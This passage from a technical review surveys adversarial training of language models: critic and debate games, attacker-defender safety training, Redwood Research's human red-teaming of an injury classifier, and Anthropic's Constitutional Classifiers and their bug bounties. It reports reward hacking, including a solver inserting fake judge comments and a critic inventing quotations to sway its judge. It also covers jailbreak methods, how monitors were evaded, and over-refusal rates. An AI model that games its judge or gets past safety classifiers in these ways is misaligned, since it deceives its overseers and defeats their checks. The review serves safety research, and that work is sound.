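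This protection has limits. In a small simulation, Ye and colleagues trained a policy whose output distribution could have only one peak to imitate a teacher whose distribution had several. The policy concentrated on a peak that it could reach when trained adversarially, but spread probability over all the outputs under ordinary fine-tuning. They consider this concentration an advantage for imitation, but it means the policy ignores part of what the teacher does. Damani and colleagues measured variety across a sample of 200 stories, which does not show how varied a model's answers to one prompt would be. Small discriminators can miss this lack of variety, as the capacity theorem showed.

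### Which remedies have been tested

Damani et al.'s comparisons support using story descriptions and multiplying rewards. Ye et al. and Cai et al. tested several other remedies by removing or changing them. The table shows GPT-4o's scores.

| Remedy | Result of the ablation |
|---|---|
| Warm-up of both models | 50.8 with it, 49.7 without the policy's warm-up, 49.0 without the discriminator's |
| Comparison loss instead of separate labels | 48.9 against 47.9 |
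| Discriminator the same size as the policy | 48.9 against 47.8 when a 3-billion-parameter policy faced one of 7 billion; 50.8 against 50.5 when a 7-billion-parameter policy faced one of 14 billion |
| Critic that compares pairs | Rewards varied widely without comparisons |
| Option to declare a tie | Crucial for performance |

There is less evidence for the other remedies. Damani and colleagues describe their replay buffers, warm-up and accuracy gate without testing them separately, and they chose a bounded reward on the basis of a mathematical argument. They say engineering reduced training instability but did not eliminate it. Huang and colleagues chose a discriminator smaller than the policy after a larger one separated the two sources much faster, but they did not compare the resulting policies.

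### What a high score certifies

A high score means that a response resembles the references more than it resembles the policy's other outputs. *TAD* describes its reward as measuring "learned teacher-likeness, not ground-truth task success". Whether a high-scoring response is also likely to be correct depends on how well the discriminator detects mistakes. In bug fixing, a policy trained on the discriminator's reward alone learned to make edits that looked human but did not fix more bugs. Damani and colleagues point out that if correctness had been easy to recognise, the discriminator would have acted as a verifier and accuracy would have risen.

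Cai and colleagues' method, which uses no verifier, beat the best comparable baseline by 13.7 points on an arithmetic game and 8.2 points on general mathematics. Their critic writes out its reasoning before it decides, and it is given the expert's answer alongside the policy's, so it can detect when the two disagree. The comparison doesn't help when a wrong answer is hard to recognise even beside a right one.

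Resemblance to the reference answers is also a poor substitute for safety. If the reference writers answered a dangerous request, a policy that refuses it scores low because the discriminator can easily tell its response from theirs. The score changes as the policy does, and Huang and colleagues warn against reading it as a calibrated measure of quality that holds for any policy.

The experiments with VARL, GAD, Cooper and GLARE evaluated the trained policies. None included the test that Farnia and Ozdaglar ran on image networks, in which they froze the final judge and trained a new attacker against it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a judge that keeps learning can restrain the policy it trains with, but they don't show whether that judge would be hard to fool once its training stops.

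## Experiments that train a critic or attacker under a fixed judge

In the last of the four designs, a fixed judge evaluates the interaction between the policy and a critic or an attacker. The judge can be a program that runs tests, a safety classifier or another language model.

Such a game can be no more reliable than its judge, and a good critic or attacker can make the judge's rare mistakes more harmful. Suppose the judge is a fact-checker that wrongly rejects 2% of true statements, and a biography contains 26 statements, all true. If the critic picks a statement at random, the biography fails 2% of the time. But if the checker's mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that it is wrong about at least one of the 26, and a critic that learns to pick those statements can make the biography fail that often.

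### Critics trained on inserted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early example of a trained critic. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then wrote the reviews they would have given if they had found those bugs themselves. People then compared critiques of the same code. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained CriticGPT to raise that model's score. OpenAI did not train the model that wrote the code against the critic.

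CriticGPT found more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. A critic that lists more suspected problems usually finds more real ones but also raises more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance after training by sampling many critiques and selecting among them with a score that included a bonus for each flagged passage. Contractors working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

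Developers who insert a bug into a program know one thing the critic should find, but they have no labels for the rest of the program. A person still has to check any complaint about another line, which is impractical when critiques supply the reward for thousands of training steps.

### One suspected fault at a time

Mian Wu, Gavin Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLAC*, give the checking to an automatic validator. Their method is for tasks with too many requirements to check one by one. Let $R(x,y,c)$ be 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $c$, and 0 if it does not. A response is fully correct only if the lowest of these values is 1, so a critic $\kappa$ that always names a failed criterion, if there is one, can replace the full list:

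$$\max_\pi \min_\kappa\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;c\sim\kappa(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[R(x,y,c)\big].$$

The critic earns 1 point if the validator confirms the fault; otherwise the policy earns the point. With a weaker critic, the two objectives differ. If the critic finds a fault in only 60% of flawed responses, a flawed response still earns the policy 0.4 points on average.

In one task, the policy writes a short biography, the critic names a fact that is probably wrong, and FactScore, an automatic method, checks that fact against Wikipedia. The share of correct facts from an 8-billion-parameter policy rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The 50 people in the test set were new to the policy, but FactScore also scored the test, so any false claim it accepts would count as a success in both training and testing.

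The programming task had a more independent evaluation, because the critic proposed test cases during training but the final policies were scored on public benchmarks with their own tests. One model's average score rose from 50.8 to 53.2 and another's from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 52.3 and 55.9 after training on the dataset's supplied tests. *RLAC* reports 97.5% fewer test runs than training on the supplied tests, but most of the reduction comes from using 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. It ran roughly a quarter as many tests per problem.

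When the validator gave random verdicts in the biography task, a 4-billion-parameter policy ended with 60.7% correct facts, slightly below the 61.9% it had before training. With a working validator, the policy reached 82.5% when the critic was frozen and 81.7% when the critic was trained. But with the frozen critic, the policy reached its higher percentage by writing less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with the trained critic.

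In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Training the critic helped the policy only slightly. The policy solved 93.3% of the 164 problems in the HumanEval programming benchmark with the trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of about two problems.

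### Critics trained to help a particular policy

A critic's reward can also depend on whether its advice works. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, found that a judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but these critiques barely improved a given policy's revisions. Larger policies improved much more after reading the same critique. Kim and colleagues therefore train each critic for the policy, or "actor", that will use its critiques.

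The critic writes four critiques of the same draft, and the policy revises the draft once for each. A fixed judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the draft, critique and revision. It gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, the policy followed it, and that part of the response improved. The critic trains on these scores, and then the policy trains to prefer its successful revisions to its first drafts. The two models alternate for three rounds.

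The table gives the policy's scores on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks.

| Source of critiques for training the policy | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.3 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 75.4 |
| Critic with 8 billion parameters, trained for a smaller Llama model | 74.6 |
| Critic with 8 billion parameters, trained for this policy | 76.0 |
| The same, with critic and policy alternating | 76.7 |

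The content of the critiques mattered. Before the policy had trained on any revisions, a critique of the draft it was revising raised its score by 2.8 points. A critique of a different draft raised it by only 0.6, less than the 1.0 from revising without a critique.

Kim and colleagues also used judges that had no part in training. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored two other benchmarks, where the alternating method also did best. On 50 writing prompts, human annotators preferred the alternating version 36 times and the version with a critic trained only once 5 times, with 8 ties. Claude Opus 4.8 rescored some of the training examples and picked the same best critique as the training judge for 89.5% of prompts.

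These checks make it unlikely that the gains come only from quirks of gpt-oss-120B. But the game is cooperative, so if the judge overrates a certain kind of revision, both the critic and the policy benefit and neither has an incentive to expose the mistake. No outside opponent searched for such mistakes.

### Debate as a training reward

In a debate, one player loses whenever the other fools the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether debate reduces reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model's verdicts supply the reward. One policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, acts both as a solver, which answers a competition-style mathematics problem, and as a critic, which argues that the answer is wrong. A frozen, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then reads both and votes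 eight times on whether the answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The judge alone solves 66.7% of the held-out problems, which makes it weak enough for the test to be meaningful. The policy starts slightly below that and soon surpasses the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key only to measure results, except in a comparison run where they trained on it directly.

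| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the answer key. The difference after accuracy peaked matters more, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with correctness. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak, and the verdicts remained informative for much longer.

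In the run without a critic, the solver used crude tricks, adding comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Debate suppressed these tricks, although the solver still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

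Debate training also takes more compute. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of four for stability and used only half of each batch to train the solver, so accuracy took longer to peak. A frozen critic would have saved compute, but in preliminary runs it did no better than having no critic.

### When the critic hacks the judge

In early runs with no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising critiques above a limit of between 50 and 150 words. They think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

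The reward explains why critics behave this way. If the solver is right 75% of the time and the judge never makes a mistake, the critic can get an average reward of at most 0.25. It can get more only by persuading the judge to reject correct answers. As the solver improves, the critic gets less reward from honest criticism and can gain more by deceiving the judge.

The critic's behaviour changed accordingly. When its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws, it often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and it ended up behaving like a critic told to argue against every solution. It pointed out real gaps in the solver's reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of the problem.

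A weaker judge made the problem worse. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply once to the critique raised accuracy close to that of the standard judge with no reply, though the solver's replies contained accusations and text in capital letters.

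Accuracy also rose in a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, but the critic exploited the judge with false objections and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy for the starting model, which left the players little to learn about mathematics. This explanation remains untested because the two studies also used different models and training methods.

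### Difficulty of defending the truth

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics with the answer key, on fixed solutions, to find out what limited them. One critic only had to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. Another was rewarded when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions and refute wrong ones, and it improved only slowly. A critic can therefore learn to tell whether a solution is correct long before it learns to convince this judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too hard to sway or its votes too noisy.

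The task is also difficult because the judge must rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. If the critic shows that the fourth step of a solution is invalid, the answer could still be right, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. In the theory of debate, the players narrow a dispute to one step that the judge can check. They can't do this with a single short critique, so this experiment provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments.

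The answer key gives a reliable, independent measure of the policy's accuracy, but no outside opponent tested the judge. Kenton and colleagues had solvers and critics from nearby points in training play each other. Win rates became fairly stable after about 40% of training, with no clear cycles. All these players came from one run, though, and a critic trained separately might have found other weaknesses.

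### Attackers and defenders with different goals

An attacker changes the policy's input instead of criticising its output. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (Rui Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an adversarial model writes prompts to which the policy's replies score badly on a fixed reward model, and the policy then trains on those prompts. The two models take turns. Zheng and colleagues proved that an idealised version converges to a Nash equilibrium, and they reported that both models generalised better after this training.

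*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvGame, which trains an attacker model and a defender model at the same time. The attacker receives a request labelled harmful or benign and rewrites it without changing its meaning. The defender sees only the rewritten version. It should comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. The two models have separate weights because, Paulus and colleagues argue, a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is not safe to deploy.

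They also argue that the game should not be zero-sum. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as benign or a benign one as harmful. The table compares the two schemes for a harmful request.

| Defender's reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward if zero-sum | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
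|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related information | High | Low | Low |
| The harmful content requested | Low | High | High |
| Gibberish | Low | High | Low |

A fixed language model decides which of two replies is better. Paulus and colleagues prefer comparisons because language models are unreliable at scoring a reply on its own. In their published sample instructions, the judge still gives each reply a score from 0 to 10, but it sees both replies side by side. When the judge scored replies separately, the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. Validation rewards looked better in that run, though they came from a different judge, and a developer relying on them alone would have chosen the less safe model.

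Under the same instructions, the judge must reward deflection even if the request is harmless. What counts as harmful therefore depends on the dataset's labels, and the defender learns the wrong behaviour from a mislabelled request even if the judge follows its instructions perfectly.

### A tabular equilibrium with a hidden request

Paulus and colleagues argue that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium in the tabular setting. For each prompt, the defender faces the ordinary training problem with a KL penalty, which has exactly one solution no matter how often the attacker sends that prompt. Given that defender policy, the attacker's problem also has a single solution. In Formenti and colleagues' tabular game, the follower could converge independently of the leader for the same reason.

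The defender's reward also depends on the original request, which the defender never sees. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium policy would need access to it. Suppose an ambiguous prompt can come from either a harmful or a benign request. Deflecting earns 1 point if the request was harmful and 0 if it was benign, while complying earns the reverse. Before the penalty, deflecting earns 0.8 on average if 80% of these prompts come from harmful requests, but only 0.2 if 20% do. The attacker controls that percentage by choosing when to send the prompt, so the defender's best policy depends on the attacker's. The argument therefore separates the two problems only if every prompt reveals enough about the original request.

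### Results against outside attackers

Paulus and colleagues evaluated their defenders using GPT-4o as the judge, which had not judged any training exchanges. They had trained on the plain requests in WildJailbreak and tested on its adversarial prompts, where the attack success rate fell from 69.6% to 8.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 58.6% to 6.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on most general benchmarks stayed close to those of the original models.

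The Llama model also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks. Its compliance with them fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while Qwen's fell only from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker Llama attacker, which may not have produced enough difficult benign prompts for its defender to learn from.

MAGIC, a method by Wen and colleagues, trains the two models in turn, freezing one while the other learns. The attacker first learns to imitate examples of 20 rewriting strategies, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refused to act as an attacker. The game is zero-sum apart from a format bonus.

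Both teams ran published attack methods that they had not used in training. The table gives success rates on HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts, while GCG uses the target model's gradients.

| Attack method | AdvGame, before and after | MAGIC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% → 7.2% | 44.4% → 25.3% |
| TAP | 48.8% → 10.0% | 63.8% → 35.6% |
| GCG | 61.6% → 25.3% | 43.9% → 11.3% |

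These are the strongest outside tests in any of the critic and attacker experiments, and both methods clearly helped. But the columns do not show which method is better. Before either team trained the model, the GCG success rates they measured differed by 18 points, so the two evaluations must have differed in other ways.

MAGIC's defender remained vulnerable to stronger attacks. Another automated method, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded 54.7% of the time, down from 75.0% before training. In multi-turn conversations, at least one of ten strategies succeeded for 85.4% of harmful requests, down from 94.9%.

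MAGIC's results also depended on the choice of judge. On plain HarmBench requests, the harmful response rate fell from 25.0% to 1.9% when judged by Qwen3Guard, the classifier that had supplied the training reward. In a separate evaluation judged by GPT-4o, it fell from 25.6% to 13.4%. The rates were nearly the same for the original model but far apart for the trained one, which would be expected if the defender had learned to exploit Qwen3Guard's mistakes. But Liu and colleagues' self-play model, which was trained with a different judge, shows a similar gap, with 4.7% in one evaluation and 19.4% in the other. The two evaluations may just classify safety-trained models' replies differently. Human labels for the disputed replies could show which explanation is right.

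### Simultaneous and alternating updates

Paulus and colleagues expect alternating training to be inefficient and possibly unstable. In theory, a long phase against a frozen opponent helps by bringing the learner closer to the best response that the equilibrium theorems assume. But the learner may specialise in beating that opponent, which changes in the next phase. Simultaneous updates avoid long training against a fixed opponent, but the two players can circle an equilibrium, as in the exclamation-mark game.

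No experiment isolates the effect of the update schedule. AdvGame and MAGIC also differ in their rewards, judges, training algorithms and ideal replies. Paulus and colleagues compare their Llama defender with one from LifelongSA, an alternating method. WildJailbreak attacks had a success rate of 0.1% against the LifelongSA model and 6.4% against the AdvGame model. However, the LifelongSA model complied with only 11.2% of benign prompts, compared with 69.9% for the AdvGame model. The two also started from different versions of Llama, so the comparison mainly shows two different compromises between safety and helpfulness.

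There is better evidence on whether the attacker should learn, because AdvGame and MAGIC each also trained a defender against an attacker that did not learn to break it. In AdvGame, this raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 16.6%. In MAGIC, it lowered the rate from 19.8% to 12.7%, but the defender also refused more harmless requests. It complied with 81.2% of XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, compared with 94.5% for the defender trained against a learning attacker. In MAGIC, training the attacker therefore mainly reduced unnecessary refusals.

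To stabilise training in AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues generate prompts and replies with a running average of each model's weights instead of the latest weights. Removing this averaging had the largest effect in their tests, raising the success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 49.5%. Leaving the attacker untrained raised it much less.

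## Safety classifiers in a human red-teaming project and in deployment

The attackers in the previous experiments were language models. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research instead hired people to find a classifier's mistakes. It then trained the classifier on those mistakes, hoping that it would almost never fail.

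### A classifier for injuries in stories

The classifier filtered the output of a language model fine-tuned on fan fiction, which was given three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. The classifier had to reject any fourth sentence that introduced a new injury to a person or animal. Injuries at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted, as did illness and death. After a rejection, the model generated another fourth sentence, up to 100 times.

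Ziegler and colleagues used injuries to stand in for catastrophes, meaning failures so harmful that even one is too many. They assumed that people can recognise a catastrophe but that checking outputs is expensive. A developer might pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs during training but not hundreds of millions in deployment, so the classifier has to work without human review once deployed. They chose a task that non-experts could judge easily but no program could label.

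The first classifier trained on 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of a prompt and its continuation. Three rounds of attack followed:

- Contractors wrote snippets by hand while watching the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it contained an injury and the classifier gave that a probability below 5%. This round added 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. This added 12,514 examples.
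- Contractors edited injurious snippets with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how far each one lowered the score. This added 4,904 examples.

Human labellers then checked the results and found an injury in 46% of the handwritten snippets, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites. If the team had assumed that every successful attack contained an injury, much of the new training data would have been mislabelled.

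Ziegler and colleagues also tried training a language model as the attacker, rewarding it for snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. The snippets lacked variety, and the classifiers often disagreed because one had rejected harmless text. Bukharin and colleagues later made a similar idea work for reward models.

### A very strict threshold

The team accepted a sentence only if the classifier put the probability of injury below about 0.2%. To choose this threshold, they asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered continuations. If filtering doesn't reduce quality, people should prefer the filtered continuation half the time. The team picked the strictest threshold at which they could be confident that people would prefer it at least 48% of the time.

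At that threshold the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. This works for a story generator, which can try another continuation because most stories have many harmless ones, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be of little use. Ziegler and colleagues credit the strict threshold with much of their system's reliability and leave open whether such a threshold would work for other tasks.

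With this threshold, the filter was reliable on ordinary text even before adversarial training. Of 100,033 test snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and the first and final classifiers each missed two of these. The estimated share of injurious sentences in the filtered output was 0.0030% before adversarial training and 0.0022% after, but both confidence intervals extend down to zero, so the test shows no measurable improvement.

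Adversarial training did make it harder for people to find failures deliberately. The table gives the average time a contractor needed for one successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Target | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| Final classifier | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Ziegler and colleagues wrote in their NeurIPS abstract that the time without the tool had tripled, but their updated paper gives a factor of 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5.

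In its announcement of the project, Redwood Research estimated that finding one failure of the first classifier by labelling random samples would take 30,000 samples and cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. Most of the saving came from searching deliberately, since contractors without the tool took only seven minutes longer to find a failure.

The final classifier also caught most of the attacks that had fooled earlier versions, while attacks that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too. This suggests that retraining removed old weaknesses without adding many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder. The worst of ten sampled attacks on the first classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst of ten on the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. This evidence is slight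 because only one researcher rated these small samples, though without knowing which classifier each attack had fooled.

### The team's second thoughts

Redwood Research later added a note to its announcement saying its tone had been "overly positive" given the weak results. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The team had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. Random samples still contained failures, and adversarial training had not made those failures less common.

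Blatant failures remained too. After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a sentence that openly described a character's violent death. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough to pass.

A follow-up check showed how little the classifier had learned from the attacks. When the team raised the threshold to 50%, the classifier called more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set harmless. Yet labellers had marked 79% of the rewrites in the training set as injurious. (The paper puts that share at 62%, perhaps because it leaves out snippets marked "Unsure", which the team treated as injurious in training.)

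The strict threshold had hidden this problem. If adversarial training raises a snippet's score from 0.1% to 1%, the filter rejects it and the attack counts as defeated, even though the classifier still gives the snippet a 99% probability of being harmless. Much of the measured gain may have consisted of small shifts like this among very low scores.

The team partly blamed the model's size. It had 304 million parameters and was trained on only about 6,000 human-written adversarial examples, but the task required it to understand thousands of ways a story can describe or imply an injury. If the model was too small, this would be approximation error, as described in the earlier section on capacity. But the 99% figure comes from held-out rewrites, and the classifier made only one pass through its training data, so too few examples or too little training could also explain it.

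The instructions were also a problem. Contractors were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote injuries that only just counted. In a typical example, a remark about the previous day hinted at a killing. Training on such cases gave the classifier little practice with blatant ones. The team thought it should have rewarded contractors for writing more severe injuries and built tools to help them do so.

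The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites. Contractors could keep using a trick that worked, so many of the examples exposed the same weakness. With many small rounds of attack and retraining, the classifier might have learned each trick quickly, so that contractors had to look for others.

Finally, the team suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of the attacks, much as a verifier can learn a prover's "tell". Text edited word by word with a tool can look odd, and a classifier can learn to give odd text a higher score without getting better at detecting injuries. The timing experiment cannot rule this out, because the training data included both handwritten and tool-assisted attacks. A test with a new kind of attack would have been more informative.

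The team also came to regret its choice of task. The classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand a sentence, so a bigger model would have improved the results without revealing much about alignment. The team worried most about catastrophes that require skill, such as an AI system hacking the data centre it runs in. A system skilled enough to cause such a catastrophe should easily be able to avoid causing it, given the right training. To study such failures, the team suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator itself.

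The team did not consider the project a clean negative result either, because so much could have been done better. It showed that robustness on a hard task is difficult to achieve in a project with this many flaws. The team thought it gave little evidence about whether adversarial training would work on a more tractable task with better execution.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses safety classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the first generation. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. For example, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Language models use the rules to write harmful and harmless examples for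 training two classifiers. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

The training was adversarial only in part. Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased the examples and combined them with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They also gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and asked it to write new attacks. In the published account, that model does not learn from the classifier's mistakes, and nobody selects the attacks that the classifier misses. By the definition used here, this is closer to training on a broad collection of attacks than to a contest between two learners. People did provide some feedback between versions, since weaknesses found by testers led to changes in the design. (Sharma and colleagues left out some details for security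 reasons, so the full process may be more adversarial than it appears.)

The researchers were mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a domain. Someone without expertise who wanted to build a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions, so one lucky answer would be of limited use. To look for universal jailbreaks, the researchers ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. They invited 405 people, set ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but it relied on an implementation error that let part of a reply through after the classifier had flagged it.

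The prototype tested in this bounty refused far too many harmless requests for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then trained more practical classifiers and tested them automatically rather than with human red-teamers. With these classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held out from training, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

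Later tests were less favourable to the first generation. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* mentions a bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested its own implementation of the original design. Red-teamers, who were paid to attack the system, found four jailbreaks that got it to answer every target question. These took an average of 27 hours' work each.

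These jailbreaks may be less useful to attackers than they seem, because they can also make the model less accurate. Two attacks on the older system cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Because the size of the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

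### The second generation

The original design judged inputs and outputs separately, and red-teamers exploited this separation. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the prompt. It was more robust but took 50% more computation than the older pair. They then added a first-stage classifier that used less computation, checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms were acceptable at the first stage because a flag led only to a second check.

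The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe. As Claude writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the reply.

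Averaging the probe's score with an external classifier's helps because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges with red-teamers, the probe and an external classifier agreed less closely in their scores than two external classifiers did. An attack that fools one is therefore less likely to fool both. But those attacks were written before the probe was trained, so this test does not show how well the combination resists attackers who adapt to it.

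Cunningham and colleagues again used human red-teamers for this, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Refusals in production | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
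| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Anthropic estimates that this version adds roughly 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

How much the refusal rate fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Compared with the first-generation system in the table, the drop is about a third. The two-stage classifier refused less often than the final version. The 0.05% rate comes from a month-long trial in which the classifiers scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

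The evidence for greater robustness is also weaker than the table suggests. Red-teamers found 14 vulnerabilities across the first-generation and final systems. If both systems were equally vulnerable per query, the final one would still have had at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time, because it received fewer queries. Even this calculation treats queries as independent, although red-teamers build on their earlier attempts. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the later tests replaced half the questions and offered larger rewards. The drop in vulnerabilities could be due to chance, although the drop in cost is far too large for that.

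### How much testing a rare failure needs

Suppose a developer wants to show that a classifier fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 ordinary inputs. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, the developer needs enough trials that a classifier with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would pass the test at most 5% of the time:

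$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(0.99999)} \approx 300{,}000.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below $p$ takes about $3/p$ trials if none of them fail, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million trials. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about $4.7/p$. For a bound of 1 in 100,000, that is 300,000 trials with no failures or 474,000 with one. At Redwood Research's labelling costs, 300,000 trials would cost about $100,000. Ziegler and colleagues had only 100,033 test snippets, so they had little chance of detecting a change in a failure rate of 2 or 3 in 100,000.

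The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Attackers don't choose inputs at random, so random testing cannot bound their success rate, however large the test. Redwood's final classifier let through an injury in roughly 1 of every 45,000 filtered sentences, yet a contractor with the right tool could fool it in 26 minutes.

Participants in bug bounties search for flaws deliberately, which makes bounties a better test of security. But the results depend on who takes part, how much time they spend and what tools they have. For example, no participant in the bounty for Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage classifier found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty then found several, using substantial effort and automated tools. The conference abstract for *Constitutional Classifiers++* covers the two-stage version and reports only the bounty's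 result.

The number of attackers also matters. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final version in about 1,700 hours. At the same rate, equally skilled attackers who spent 10,000 hours on it after release would find about six, though an estimate from a single event is very uncertain. Once someone publishes a vulnerability, other people can use it too. Developers therefore need to keep testing and retraining a deployed classifier, and a bounty is most useful for measuring how much work an attack takes.

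### Keeping the monitor out of training

Redwood Research's injury classifier and Anthropic's classifiers all served as filters, and nobody used their scores to train the models they protected. Redwood considered using reinforcement learning to train its story generator against the classifier, but decided that this would mainly save the compute needed for repeated sampling.

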